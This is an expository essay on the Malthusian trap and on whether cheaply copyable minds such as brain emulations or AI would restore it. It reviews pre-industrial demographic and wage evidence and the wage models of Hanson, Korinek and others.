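# Pre-industrial Malthusian demography as a model for copyable minds

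## The Malthusian trap and the claim that copying would restore it

The Malthusian trap is an economic model that explains why, for most of history, better farming increased the population but did not make people lastingly richer. It is named after Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who set out the argument in 1798. Economic historians apply the model mainly to farming societies before about 1800. Since the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson and others have used it to forecast the wages of minds that run as software. They claim that cheap copying of such minds would bring the trap back in a stronger form.

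### Malthus's loop

Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, two philosophers who expected human society to improve without limit. He assumed that people need food and that the attraction between the sexes will persist. He argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, a figure he took from the United States, while the food from a given territory could at best grow by a fixed amount in the same period. In his example, Britain starts with seven million people and enough food for them, and both double in the first 25 years. After 50 years there are 28 million people and food for 21 million, and after a century there are 112 million people and food for 35 million.

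The argument holds without these ratios, as long as each extra worker on the same land adds less to the harvest than the one before, so that output per head falls as the population grows. Economists call this diminishing returns. They call land a fixed factor, meaning an input that production requires and nobody can increase.

The model then runs as a loop. Suppose a new crop raises income. People marry earlier and lose fewer of their children, so births exceed deaths. The additional workers share the same fields, so each produces less, and income falls until births and deaths balance again. Malthus started the loop with population growth instead. Food that supported seven million people must now feed eight million, so each person gets an eighth less. Labourers compete for work, wages drop and food prices rise. The poor put off marriage, and population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour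 encourages farmers to hire more workers, plough new land and manure the old, until the food supply catches up with the population and the cycle repeats. Malthus thought that these swings were real but irregular, and that historians had missed them because they wrote about the upper classes.

The same reasoning made Malthus doubt that poor relief could work. Suppose the rich raised every labourer's pay from eighteen pence a day to five shillings. The country would have no more meat than before, so buyers would bid up its price. If farmers produced more, Malthus expected the population to outgrow the extra food. In this model, a transfer to every worker increases the population, as any other rise in income would.

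### Where the wage comes to rest

The loop settles at the floor wage, the wage at which a population neither grows nor shrinks. The economic historian Gregory Clark gives the modern statement of this model in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Its chapter *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* explains that the floor wage depends only on what determines births and deaths, not on production technology. A better plough therefore lets a country support more people but does not change the floor wage.

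Economists often call this income "subsistence", which can be confused with starvation. But it can be far above the bare survival level, the least income on which a person can stay alive and keep working. England's population was constant in the mid-seventeenth century, so its workers were by definition at the floor wage. Yet *The determinants of income in a Malthusian equilibrium* (2011) points out that even unskilled farm labourers earned well above the biological minimum of about 1,500 calories a day.

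Custom accounts for part of the gap. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo defined the "natural price" of labour as the price that lets labourers keep up their numbers "without either increase or diminution". He included the comforts that habit had made essential. People who will not start a family without a decent house stop growing in number at a higher wage than people who will.

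Malthus called this kind of restraint a preventive check. It slows population growth by lowering births, and in England it operated mainly through late marriage. A labourer who lived tolerably on eighteen pence a day as a single man would hesitate to divide that sum among four or five. Servants in rich households ate well and did light work, and most stayed single because they would lose both advantages if they married. A positive check slows growth by raising deaths, and Malthus found it chiefly among the children of the poor. Travellers' reports suggested that positive checks were strong in China. Malthus reasoned that if the Chinese really did marry early while their population stayed constant, famine and the abandonment of infants must be preventing its growth.

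Living standards in the Malthusian trap depend a good deal on which check limits population. Late marriage lowers births at every level of income, so births and deaths balance at a smaller population and a higher wage. Two countries with the same land and farming technology can therefore both be in the trap while one is much better off.

The harsher popular image comes partly from the phrase "iron law of wages". In an "Open Letter" (1863) to a workers' committee in Leipzig, Ferdinand Lassalle told German workers that an iron and cruel law held their pay to subsistence. When pay rose, workers would marry and have more children until it fell again, and if it fell too low, emigration and childlessness would reduce their numbers until it recovered. But by subsistence Lassalle meant what a given people needs to live and propagate "in the manner in which it is accustomed", and he allowed that this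 standard could slowly rise. If goods became cheap quite suddenly, during a long period of rising demand for labour, workers might come to consider them necessities.

Marx wrote in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875) that Lassalle's only contribution to the "iron law of wages" was the word "iron", borrowed from a poem by Goethe, and that the reasoning was Malthus's. He added that if Malthus was right, abolishing wage labour would achieve nothing, because the law would then govern every social system. Marx meant this as a complaint against Lassalle's followers, but it describes the model correctly, since births and deaths drive the loop regardless of who owns the land.

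### Copyable minds

A copyable mind runs as software and can be duplicated, along with its memories and skills, by its owner or by itself. It might be an AI system that does human work, or an emulation, which is the case Hanson has studied most. To make an emulation, engineers would scan a particular human brain, record the features and connections of its cells, and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. If the model is good enough, it responds to what it sees and hears much as the original person would, and it can hold down a job. Hanson called such a mind an "upload" in 1994 and later an "em". No one has yet emulated a human brain.

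In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book on the subject, a new copy starts with the same memories, personality and training as the original, unlike a child or a biological clone. The copy and the original diverge only as their experiences do.

### Hanson's argument of 1994

In the founding text, a magazine article titled *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would follow if engineers learned to emulate brains before they learned to write human-level AI. He thought the most dramatic consequence would be a population explosion, and he argued for it through a chain of premises.

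The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers and bodies for them, because a copy needs no upbringing or schooling before it starts work. Reproduction would then be limited economically, by who would pay for copies, and politically, by who would try to stop the copying.

Hanson considered willingness and money together, using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. She is indifferent to having company, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She might well agree if she judges that the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard. If wages are well above that minimum, nobody has to donate the hardware, because the copy can borrow the price of its brain and body, repay the loan from its earnings, and still prefer existing to not existing.

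From there the wage can only fall. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and renting, powering and maintaining the computer that runs one copy costs $10,000 a year. Our lawyer would accept a life with $5,000 on top of that hardware cost, so at any wage above $15,000, another copy of her makes a profit for whoever financed it. A second lawyer, who insists on $60,000, stops copying when the wage falls that far, but the first continues and the wage keeps falling. Hanson concluded that pay in the trade would drop to near the lowest wage that any one capable upload would accept, and that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of that upload. Wages would fall more slowly in trades where no upload has experience. If the wage there also covered the cost of learning the work, somebody would finance copies to learn it.

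In Malthus's model, a farming population responds to income only if ordinary households do, so a village in which most couples marry late has an effective preventive check. Among uploads, the majority's restraint has very little effect, because a few minds willing to be copied can fill the market. Hanson attached two conditions: there must be too many such minds for them to conspire to keep their pay up, and no authority must forcibly prevent the copying. Uploads also have a counterpart to positive checks, since a copy that runs out of money faces eviction from its hardware.

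Hanson argues that the explosion ends at one of two limits. Either no capable mind thinks more copies are worth making at the current wage, or copies could not cover their living costs on a lower one. He expected the first limit to give way over time, as the minds most willing to copy themselves came to dominate the population.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that more copies would mean less wealth for each. In Malthus's account, more workers meant less for each because land was limited. Hanson's 1994 paper has no such fixed factor at its centre and relies instead on the upload population growing far faster than the uploads' total wealth. Hanson expected total wealth to rise throughout, so wealth per copy would fall only if the number of copies rose faster.

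### Why humans escaped, and why copies might not

Hanson later gave a shorter version of the argument, which Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist and frequent critic, quoted on Econlib in 2009. Hanson argued that wages have risen because economies have grown faster than anyone could feasibly raise and train people. He put median world income at roughly five times subsistence and rising, and saw two ways the rise could end. People might learn to make workers much faster, as with emulations, or economic growth might slow until ordinary births could keep pace with it. Hanson thought the slowdown was certain over thousands of years because the supply of atoms within reach is finite.

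*The Age of Em* estimates that the farming economy doubled about every thousand years and the industrial economy about every fifteen. According to Malthus, an unchecked human population doubles every 25 years, so farmers could easily multiply faster than their output grew, while industrial workers could not. Copies could outpace an economy that doubles every fifteen years, but the economy might not stay that slow. Hanson expects one run by emulations to double every month or so, driven mostly by the growth of their own numbers.

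Caplan first responded that growth need not stop, because economics is about value, not matter, and people might live like emperors in simulated worlds. But simulating a palace takes hardware that could have run another worker.

Caplan came to accept most of the central point. He wrote on Econlib when *The Age of Em* came out in 2016 that the Malthusian model had been "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but that it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software. The concession carries some weight because he disliked much of the book and fundamentally disagrees with the model for humans. In *Malthusian Myopia*, he accepts that more people means less for each in the short run (a couple's first child cuts the family's income per head by a third) but calls the model as a whole deeply flawed.

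Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* later extended the argument from emulations to intelligent machines in general. In that paper, the machines at first complement human workers and raise their wages, but later they can replace them, and wages fall. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, raised the same prospect for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human work. In Malthus's England, wages could not stay below subsistence, because the workforce shrank until they recovered. They can stay below human subsistence if workers compete with copies that can live on less than a human needs. The copies' subsistence level then sets the wage, and a fall in the number of human workers does not raise it.

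Low wages for human labour would not necessarily make humans poor. In Hanson's 1994 paper, people who own shares in the new economy grow richer while their earning power collapses. *What the Future Holds*, Caplan's plain-English restatement of Hanson's position, describes humans consuming well above subsistence among far more numerous machines that earn only enough to maintain themselves. A low wage doesn't necessarily make a copy's life bad either, since that depends on what the wage buys.

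Whether copying would restore the trap depends on seven parts of the model:

1. The fixed factor. More farmers crowded onto the same land, but factories can build more computers, so it is unclear what would play the part of land and how strongly.
2. The speed of response. Farming populations took generations to adjust to a change in income. Copies might need only as long as it takes to find hardware.
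3. The race with growth. Wages can stay up for as long as the demand for workers grows faster than their number.
4. The floor. The income at which copying stops could sit close to the hardware cost or well above it.
5. Skill. A farmer's child needed years of feeding and teaching, while a copy arrives trained.
6. Selection. If the most willing minds make the most copies, the population comes to consist of them.
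7. Control over copying. Late marriage kept some farming societies well above bare survival, and a law, an owner or an agreement among copies might do the same for software.

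## What the agrarian record shows about income and population

The Malthusian model makes two predictions that economists can check against history. Within one country, better technology should increase the population in the long run but leave income per head unchanged. Across countries, those with better land or technology should have denser populations but not higher living standards.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the prediction about countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. In their version of the model, parents spend a fixed fraction of their income on children, and each surviving child costs a fixed amount. The population holds steady when every adult raises exactly one replacement, so the amount each adult spends on children must equal the cost of one child. If parents spend a fifth of their income on children, income settles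 at five times the cost of a child, whatever the level of technology.

### Density and income before 1500

A correlation between technology and population would be weak evidence that technology raised population, because dense populations may also invent more. Ashraf and Galor therefore needed differences in technology that predated the populations they wanted to explain, and they used the number of years since the people of each territory took up farming. Early farmers could feed people who grew no food themselves, and some of those people developed writing, metalwork and states, so an early start should have left a region more advanced thousands of years later. Regions that took up farming earlier did score higher in an archaeological atlas that grades past cultures on communications, industry and transport.

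The date when farming began in a region might still reflect some hidden advantage of the people who lived there. To rule this out, Ashraf and Galor turned to the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could domesticate. These species influenced when farming began, but should have had no separate effect on population in 1500. They measured land quality by combining the share of land that farmers can plough with an index of soil and climate. They also controlled for latitude, access to coasts and rivers, and differences between continents.

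Ashraf and Galor compared population density in 1500 across 147 territories defined by modern borders. Population density was, on average, about 1.1 per cent higher where the history of farming was 1 per cent longer, and about 0.6 per cent higher where land was 1 per cent more productive. When they used only the differences in farming dates explained by the wild species available for domestication, which they could do for 96 countries, the estimated effect of a 1 per cent longer history of farming rose to 2.1 per cent.

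Income estimates exist for far fewer countries, so Ashraf and Galor measured the effects on density again in that smaller group to keep the comparison fair. The table gives the percentage change in income and density associated with a 1 per cent increase in each advantage.

| Year | Countries | Longer farming history: density | Longer farming history: income | Better land: density | Better land: income |
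|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

All the effects on density were statistically significant, but none of the effects on income was. A direct index of technology for the year 1000 showed an even wider gap. A 1 per cent advantage in technology was associated with a population 12.8 per cent denser and an income 0.06 per cent higher. Ashraf and Galor also looked at changes over time, in case some countries had a permanent advantage that the other tests missed. Advances in technology between 1000 BC and the year 1 were associated with denser populations over the following thousand years, but made little difference to income.

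The income figures, which come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, are the weak part of this study. The sample for 1500 includes Australia, Canada and Brazil, where nobody kept accounts at the time. If Maddison had filled the gaps by assuming that all pre-industrial people were about equally poor, the test would be circular. Maddison indicated that he had not, and Ashraf and Galor checked by giving less weight to countries that share the same income figure. The effects on income stayed small, though some of those for the year 1000 became marginally significant.

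The estimates are also imprecise because they cover so few countries. The margin of error around the 0.16 for 1500 runs from slightly below zero to about 0.4. Better technology clearly led mostly to larger populations, but it may also have raised incomes somewhat.

### England after the Black Death

English records allow a different kind of test because they cover wages and population in one country for six centuries. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) combines population estimates for 1250 to 1860 with the real wages (pay adjusted for prices) of unskilled building workers.

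Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues cut the English population in half. The Black Death of 1348 alone reduced it by about a third. Real day wages rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels.

The Black Death is a good test of how population affects wages because it was not a response to wages. In ordinary times it is hard to tell which is driving the other. Bouscasse and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because lords were then trying to hold wages down, helped by a 1351 law that capped pay at its pre-plague level. Wages had still risen strongly by the 1360s.

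The return to the starting point by 1630 also shows how little productivity had changed. Productivity here means how much output the same land and labour yield. In the simplest version of the model, the wage follows from productivity and the number of workers:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log workforce

The land share, α, measures how much a larger workforce lowers wages. The workforce was about the same size in 1300 and 1630, so its effect on wages was about the same at both dates, whatever the value of α. If productivity had grown by 20 per cent in between, wages would have been 20 per cent higher in 1630. They were about the same, so productivity must have been about the same too.

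Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth before 1600 was zero, though their margin of error includes about 0.4 per cent a decade, the rate they derive from the economist Michael Kremer's figures for world population between 1200 and 1500. Their method assumes that employers in a competitive market paid workers what an extra worker added to output, which is a strong assumption for medieval England. Underpaying everyone by a constant proportion would not change the result. But if workers gradually became freer to bargain, wages would have risen for that reason, and the method would count the rise as productivity growth. Correcting for this would lower the estimate.

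Productivity in England began to grow after 1600, by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. As Malthus would have expected, much of the gain still went to supporting a larger population. Real day wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity was rising, and the population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860.

The English case fits the Malthusian model well, but wages returned to equilibrium slowly, with a half-life of more than a century. A labourer born in 1400 could therefore work his whole life at wages that were only temporary in the model.

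### How rich was England before 1800?

These are daily wages. How well a household lived also depended on how many days its members worked, a number economic historians disagree sharply about.

Gregory Clark interprets the day wages as showing no lasting improvement before 1800. *The Surprising Wealth of Pre-industrial England* (Clark, Cummins and Smith, 2010) reports that real day wages exceeded their 1800 level in about half the decades from the 1200s to the 1790s. When Clark added land rents, house rents and other income from property, he still found many earlier decades richer than 1800.

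Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, work from national output and find that output per head grew by 0.17 per cent a year from 1270 to 1700, and by 0.48 per cent a year from 1700 to 1870. Even the earlier rate doubles income over 430 years. They think Clark missed this growth because he assumed that men always worked 300 days a year. By their account, the working year may have been as short as 165 days after the Black Death, and it exceeded 300 at the height of the industrial revolution. If so, multiplying day wages by 300 greatly overstates medieval labourers' incomes.

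Clark uses harvest wages to defend the claim that the working year stayed constant. Farmers paid extra for harvest work, and this premium stayed about the same from 1270 to 1870. Clark takes this as a sign that workers were fully employed at harvest time, and argues that their employment during the rest of the year did not change much either. Broadberry and colleagues reply that farmers would have paid more at harvest anyway, because the days were longer and the work was harder.

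Their strongest objection, which doesn't depend on wages, is that Clark's estimates of farm output would require at least 18 million acres of ploughed land in 1290. Official returns recorded only 13.83 million in 1871, after centuries of draining marshes and clearing woods. The extra fields would also have needed about a third of a million more working animals, while replacing the pasture that fed them. Clark's medieval output figures therefore look too high, which weakens the claim that England had not grown richer since.

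Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided guessing the length of the working year by collecting records of 6,800 payments to men hired for a whole year. Besides cash, these men usually received food and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued at the price of a fixed "respectable" basket of goods that includes 2,500 calories a day, clothing, fuel and rent. On this measure, workers gained much less from the Black Death than their day wages suggest. Their incomes began a long rise in the late sixteenth century and passed the medieval peak by the late seventeenth.

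The same records give an estimate of the working year. If men could choose between daily and yearly work, the two should have paid about the same over a year, so dividing the income from yearly work by the day wage gives the number of days a day labourer worked. Humphries and Weisdorf find fewer than 150 days in the medieval period and well over 300 during the industrial revolution.

Their income series is less informative about how poor medieval workers were. Before the Black Death, cash made up less than a fifth of the pay of workers hired by the year, and the assumed basket made up the rest. Because Humphries and Weisdorf also measure real income in baskets, the result can never fall below one basket, however badly a worker actually ate. When they used a cheaper basket for periods of low cash pay, measured income in those periods was lower and the later gains were larger. Income still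 rises after 1600 with this change, but its level before then depends partly on the assumed basket.

Clark had already looked for evidence that does not depend on wages. As people grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, so a smaller share of them need to farm. Clark, Cummins and Smith counted the occupations listed in men's wills and concluded that only about 60 per cent of English workers were in farming around 1560. Earlier estimates, based on the small share of people living in towns, ranged from 70 to almost 80 per cent.

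These estimates of the farm share imply very different growth in income. Judging by the link between farm employment and income across countries in 2007, a fall in the farm share from 75 per cent in 1500 to 40 per cent in 1817 would mean that incomes had more than tripled. Clark, Cummins and Smith instead compare 61 per cent in 1560 with 52 per cent in 1800, a figure that includes the food and raw materials that Britain had begun to import. By the same link, incomes rose by only about a third. The published version, *Malthus, wages, and preindustrial growth* (2012), again found a farm share of 60 per cent in both 1560–1579 and 1653–1660, and concluded that day wages are a sound guide to living standards after all.

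These samples stop too early. In *Puncturing the Malthus Delusion*, Wallis, Colson and Chilosi (2016) assembled about 684,000 English wills from 1540 to 1799 and found that the share of workers in farming fell rapidly between the early seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. Wills also lag behind the economy, because people make them late in life. The men in Clark's sample were about 53 on average when the courts handled their wills, while the average worker was 39, so wills from the 1650s describe the workforce of around 1640 and miss much of the shift out of farming. Wallis and colleagues date the start of that shift to about 1600, when productivity growth begins in the estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues. The agreement is reassuring because the first date comes from occupations and the second from wages and population.

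Clark's productivity series had shown no gain between the fifteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of this result to an error, since corrected, that produced a false drop of about a fifth between 1540 and 1550. They estimate that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850.

The case for growth is therefore strong after 1600 but weaker before then. Slow growth in output per head from 1270 can be compatible with no growth in productivity, because people who work more days earn more in a year even if each day's work yields no more.

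Growth in income would not by itself disprove the Malthusian model. In the figures of Broadberry and colleagues, farm output and population grew at the same rate between 1270 and 1870, so farm output per head did not rise, while industry and services grew faster. The two-sector model in *The determinants of income in a Malthusian equilibrium* predicts roughly this pattern. In that model, better farming has no effect on the income at which the population settles, but better industry raises it, because cheaper cloth makes a household better off without reducing the cost of feeding a child.

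### Golden ages

Some societies seem to have prospered for centuries before the industrial revolution. Historians usually cite classical Greece, Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and Holland. These periods of prosperity could not have happened if income had always stayed at one fixed level.

Guthmann, in *The Malthusian Trap Never Existed*, goes further and rejects the model. Guthmann distrusts medieval wage data and instead uses the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000 as a sign of prosperity. In the Greek world around 300 BC, that share was 30 to 35 per cent. Europe under the early Roman Empire had about 7 million town dwellers in more than 400 towns, and the city of Rome held nearly a million people. By the seventh century only 30 to 40 such towns remained, and Europe did not regain the Roman rate of urbanisation until the nineteenth century. Guthmann sees long periods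 of growth and decline in these figures, but no level to which the economy kept returning.

Towns are a doubtful measure of income, however. Ashraf and Galor point out that in a Malthusian world better technology makes a country denser, and perhaps more urban, without making its people richer. England is also a difficult case for Guthmann. Only about 5 per cent of the English lived in towns of this size in 1500, yet if Clark, Cummins and Smith are right, some 40 per cent of workers were outside farming by 1560. Many weavers, traders and craftsmen lived in villages.

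Guthmann also attacks an unusually rigid version of the model, which assumes one subsistence income for all times and cultures. Malthus dropped that assumption in the second edition of the *Essay*, which allowed subsistence income to differ between countries, according to *The Malthusian Trap*, a short introduction on LessWrong.

In *Yes* (2023), the economic historian DeLong replied to another of Guthmann's posts, which makes the same case using urban growth. He simulated a Malthusian economy in which technology improved by 5 per cent a century and random events such as plagues and good harvests disturbed the population. In the run he describes, living standards rose for 500 years, collapsed suddenly, and then barely moved for 400 years. Chance produced both periods, though a historian who saw only the graph might look for the causes of a golden age and a dark age.

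This answers Guthmann's objection but makes the model harder to test. If income in a Malthusian economy can rise for five centuries and then stagnate for four, a graph of income alone can hardly ever count against the model. The better test is whether wages and population move together, as they did in England after the plague.

DeLong doubts that chance alone explains the prosperity of Greece or Rome. An empire that keeps the peace over a large trading area makes it worthwhile to invest in tools and roads, which raises income at first and population later, sometimes half a millennium later. A taste for luxuries can also raise income, as late marriage does.

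Bouscasse and colleagues offer another explanation. If productivity keeps growing, each gain comes before population growth has erased the last one, and wages settle at a higher level. Their estimates for pre-industrial England imply that steady productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade would eventually double the wage, and 6 per cent would quadruple it. When productivity growth slows, wages fall back over several centuries. A Malthusian economy could therefore have produced a golden age like Holland's. But the estimates are for England, so they don't establish whether Song China or Holland actually worked this way.

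### A pull on income

English incomes in this record were above bare survival, despite the Malthusian trap. Even Clark, who sees no lasting growth before 1800, puts them from 1200 onwards at two to four times those of most countries in sub-Saharan Africa today. Income also changed over time. Between 1270 and 1440 it rose by 161 per cent if the working year stayed constant, or by 70 per cent if, as Humphries and Weisdorf believe, the working year shortened. A prediction that copyable minds will end up at bare survival therefore needs evidence other than agrarian history.

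The evidence is much better for Malthus's loop as a slow pull on income. The plague is clear evidence that fewer workers meant higher wages. The effect of income on population growth is harder to establish, and estimates of it depend on how many days a year people are assumed to have worked. When Bouscasse and colleagues assume a constant working year, the population seems to have responded so little to a huge rise in income that they cannot rule out no response. When they allow for the shorter medieval working year, the rise in income is smaller and the estimated response is larger, still weak but clearly above zero.

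## What crowding does to wages: land for farmers, hardware for copies

English wages rose after the Black Death because fewer workers shared the same land. The land share, α, measures how strongly wages react to a change in the number of workers. The same arithmetic applies to copies if production needs something nobody can build more of. But copies could also end up with low wages because factories can build the hardware that copies run on, which Malthus did not consider.

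### The farmer's wage

Suppose a country produces its output, Y, with land, Z, and labour, L:

Y = A · Z^α · L^(1−α)

A stands for productivity, and α lies between 0 and 1. One per cent more land raises output by about α per cent, and one per cent more labour by about (1 − α) per cent. Doubling both would double output, but nobody can double the land, so each additional worker adds less output than the one before.

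If employers compete for workers, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. That amount is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z/L)^α

For a given level of productivity, the wage depends only on land per worker. When the workforce doubles, land per worker halves, and the wage is multiplied by (1/2)^α. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α at 0.49 for pre-industrial England when they allow for changes in the length of the working year. With that value, doubling the workforce lowers the wage by 29 per cent.

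Total output rises by 42 per cent. Landowners receive the fraction α of output as rent, so their income also rises by 42 per cent. Workers' combined income rises by the same percentage, but twice as many people share it. Productivity would have to rise by 40 per cent to keep wages where they were.

This version leaves out ploughs, animals and barns, which farmers can add as the workforce grows. Bouscasse and colleagues include them as capital in their full model. The extra capital protects wages only slightly, because it has to share the same land and so yields less and less. In their main estimates, which hold the working year constant, the land share is 0.54 and the capital share 0.23. Doubling the workforce then raises the capital stock by only about 23 per cent, and wages fall by 38 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if farmers added no capital.

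### How coal made land less important

The land share can change. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, again allowing for the working year, that it had fallen from 0.49 to about 0.22 by 1860. In the simple formula, doubling the workforce lowers the wage by 14 per cent when the share is 0.22, half as much as when it is 0.49.

They infer the fall mainly from rents. After 1760, England's labour force and capital stock grew very fast, but land rents rose only modestly. If production had still depended on land as much as before, landowners could have charged far more.

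Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the change to coal. An agrarian economy has to grow most of its energy, as food for workers, feed for draught animals and firewood. According to figures they take from the historian E. A. Wrigley, England and Wales used about 65 petajoules of energy a year in 1560, 11 per cent of it from coal. By 1850 the two countries used 1,835 petajoules a year, 92 per cent of it from coal.

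The decline in land's importance is more certain than its timing. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, so the decline may have begun well before the industrial revolution. The model cannot show this, because it holds the land share constant until 1770.

Nobody has measured α for an economy of copies, and it isn't obvious what would take the place of land. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, separates inputs that factories can reproduce from those they cannot. Computer chips are reproducible, even though a leading Nvidia chip cost around $60,000 when Korinek wrote. Land, energy and raw materials such as rare earths are in more limited supply. People may find ways to use them better, as they did by building skyscrapers on expensive land, but Korinek thinks matter, or equivalently energy, may eventually be the only input nobody can reproduce.

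### Two routes to a low wage

If copies need one of these scarce inputs, crowding can lower their wages as it lowered farmers' wages. Each new copy has less of the input to work with, so it adds less to output.

Wages can also fall when nothing is fixed. Suppose factories can build everything that production requires, including computers. Whenever a copy earns more than its hardware costs, an investor can profit by buying another machine and running another copy. Investors continue until the gap has closed, so the wage settles at the hardware cost:

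wage of a copy = (interest + depreciation) × price of the machine + power

The formula includes interest because the investor could have lent the money instead, and depreciation because the machine wears out or becomes obsolete. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, the yield on medieval capital must also cover interest and depreciation. Neither land nor the number of copies appears in the formula. Wages fall because an employer has no reason to pay more for a copy than another one would cost.

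Here is an invented example. A machine that runs one copy costs $30,000 and loses a quarter of its value each year. Interest is 5 per cent, and power costs $1,000 a year. The hardware cost is therefore 30 per cent of $30,000, plus $1,000, or $10,000 a year. If copies earn $60,000, a new machine pays for itself in about six months, so investors order as many as they can. They stop when the wage has fallen to $10,000. (If copies insist on something for themselves, as Hanson's lawyer insisted on $5,000, the wage stops falling that much sooner.)

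Copies also need buildings and tools. Suppose these cost $15 million a year in interest and depreciation per 1,000 copies. The table shows who receives the output of 1,000 copies in two invented economies. In the first, factories and builders can supply everything the copies need. In the second, the copies also need a site, and no more sites exist.

| Who is paid | Nothing fixed | Sites fixed |
|---|---|---|
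| Those who finance, replace and power the copies' hardware | $10 million | $10 million |
| Those who finance and replace buildings and tools | $15 million | $15 million |
| Owner of the site | none | $15 million |
| Total output | $25 million | $40 million |

The copies pay all their wages to the people who supply their hardware. Where the supply of sites is fixed, the site owners collect everything left over, as landlords did.

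In the economy with nothing fixed, another 1,000 copies and their equipment cost $25 million a year and produce $25 million, so the population can keep growing at the same wage. If the economy with fixed sites follows the same kind of formula as the farm economy, doubling the copies and equipment on a site costs another $25 million but adds less than $22 million in output, so nobody would pay for it and the population stops growing.

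Copies earn $10,000 in both cases because the hardware cost sets a floor on wages. In Malthus's model, too, more land means more people at the same floor wage. So low wages among copies would not by themselves show that copies had reached a natural limit.

### Machines that first help workers and then replace them

The low wages in Hanson's growth model, which he calls Malthusian, come mainly from cheap hardware. In the simplest version of the model, firms use ordinary computers, which make human workers more productive, and can also buy machines intelligent enough to replace those workers. Both kinds of computer get cheaper every year. At first, a machine that could replace a worker costs more than the worker's wage, so nobody buys one, and human wages rise in line with output per head.

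Eventually such machines become worth buying. From then on, Hanson shows, human and machine workers both earn a wage equal to the price of a machine multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which machine prices are falling. The falling price counts as depreciation because a buyer who waits a year pays less. If machine prices halve every two years and the interest rate stays constant, wages also halve every two years.

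Hanson illustrates the effect on growth with rough figures. He gives labour a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. Once machines replace workers, output growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, and the time output takes to double falls from 16 years to 18 months. The number of machines grows faster still, so consumption per mind falls.

These weights add up to less than 1 (0.77), so doubling every input less than doubles output, as if another input were fixed. That keeps growth from accelerating without limit. But the wage equation contains only the interest rate and the price of machines.

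In a more gradual version, machines take over one kind of job after another, and humans keep the jobs in which their advantage is greatest. Each machine competes with people in its own job but makes people in all other jobs more productive. The change could still be fast. Suppose jobs are ranked by the size of the human advantage, and the advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per human grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years. Human wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, unless there are always some jobs in which the human advantage is much larger.

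Korinek describes the same change by comparing three periods:

- In the Malthusian age, output depends on land and labour. Land is scarce, and people multiply until wages reach subsistence.
- In the industrial age, output depends on capital and labour. Factories can produce more capital, but the workforce grows slowly, so labour becomes the scarce input. Output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold, and wages have risen with it.
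- In the age of AGI, output depends on capital and on the sum of labour and machines. One more machine does the same job as one more worker.

Labour stops being scarce in the third period because factories can produce substitutes for it. Korinek's formula for that period leaves out land, so output can grow without limit while wages fall behind. In the Malthusian age, by contrast, both wages and output per head stagnated.

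### What a fixed factor adds

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the transition with and without a fixed factor. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time.

As long as machines and other capital are plentiful compared with the tasks they can do, human labour is scarce and earns more than a machine. If automation outpaces investment, too few tasks remain that only people can do. Some people have to work alongside machines on automated tasks, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine earns.

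Without a fixed factor, wages need not fall. In one simulation, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by about 1 per cent a year but never reaches zero. Investment keeps pace, wages continue to rise, and output grows by about 2 per cent a year.

Korinek and Suh then added minerals in fixed supply, which receive 10 per cent of output, to the same scenario. Wages peak after about ten years and, after 25 years, have fallen to what machines earn. Each new machine has fewer minerals to work with, so the return on investment declines. Investors stop expanding the capital stock when the return reaches the lowest rate they will accept, but automation continues, and labour is no longer scarce.

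A fixed factor with a small share of output can therefore turn rising wages into falling ones. But this result depends on the simulation's assumption that automation is the only technical progress and nothing else raises the productivity of machines or minerals.

The fixed factor also reduces what machines earn, because it lowers the interest rate. Korinek and Suh's illustrative figures imply that, with full automation and no fixed factor, capital earns 40 per cent a year after depreciation. Machines are so productive in this case that investors can always get that return by building another. With a fixed factor, the return eventually falls to 4 per cent. In the invented example above, the machine would cost $20,500 a year at 40 per cent interest and $9,700 at 4 per cent. Competition from new hardware can therefore leave wages well above the level that crowding would push them to.

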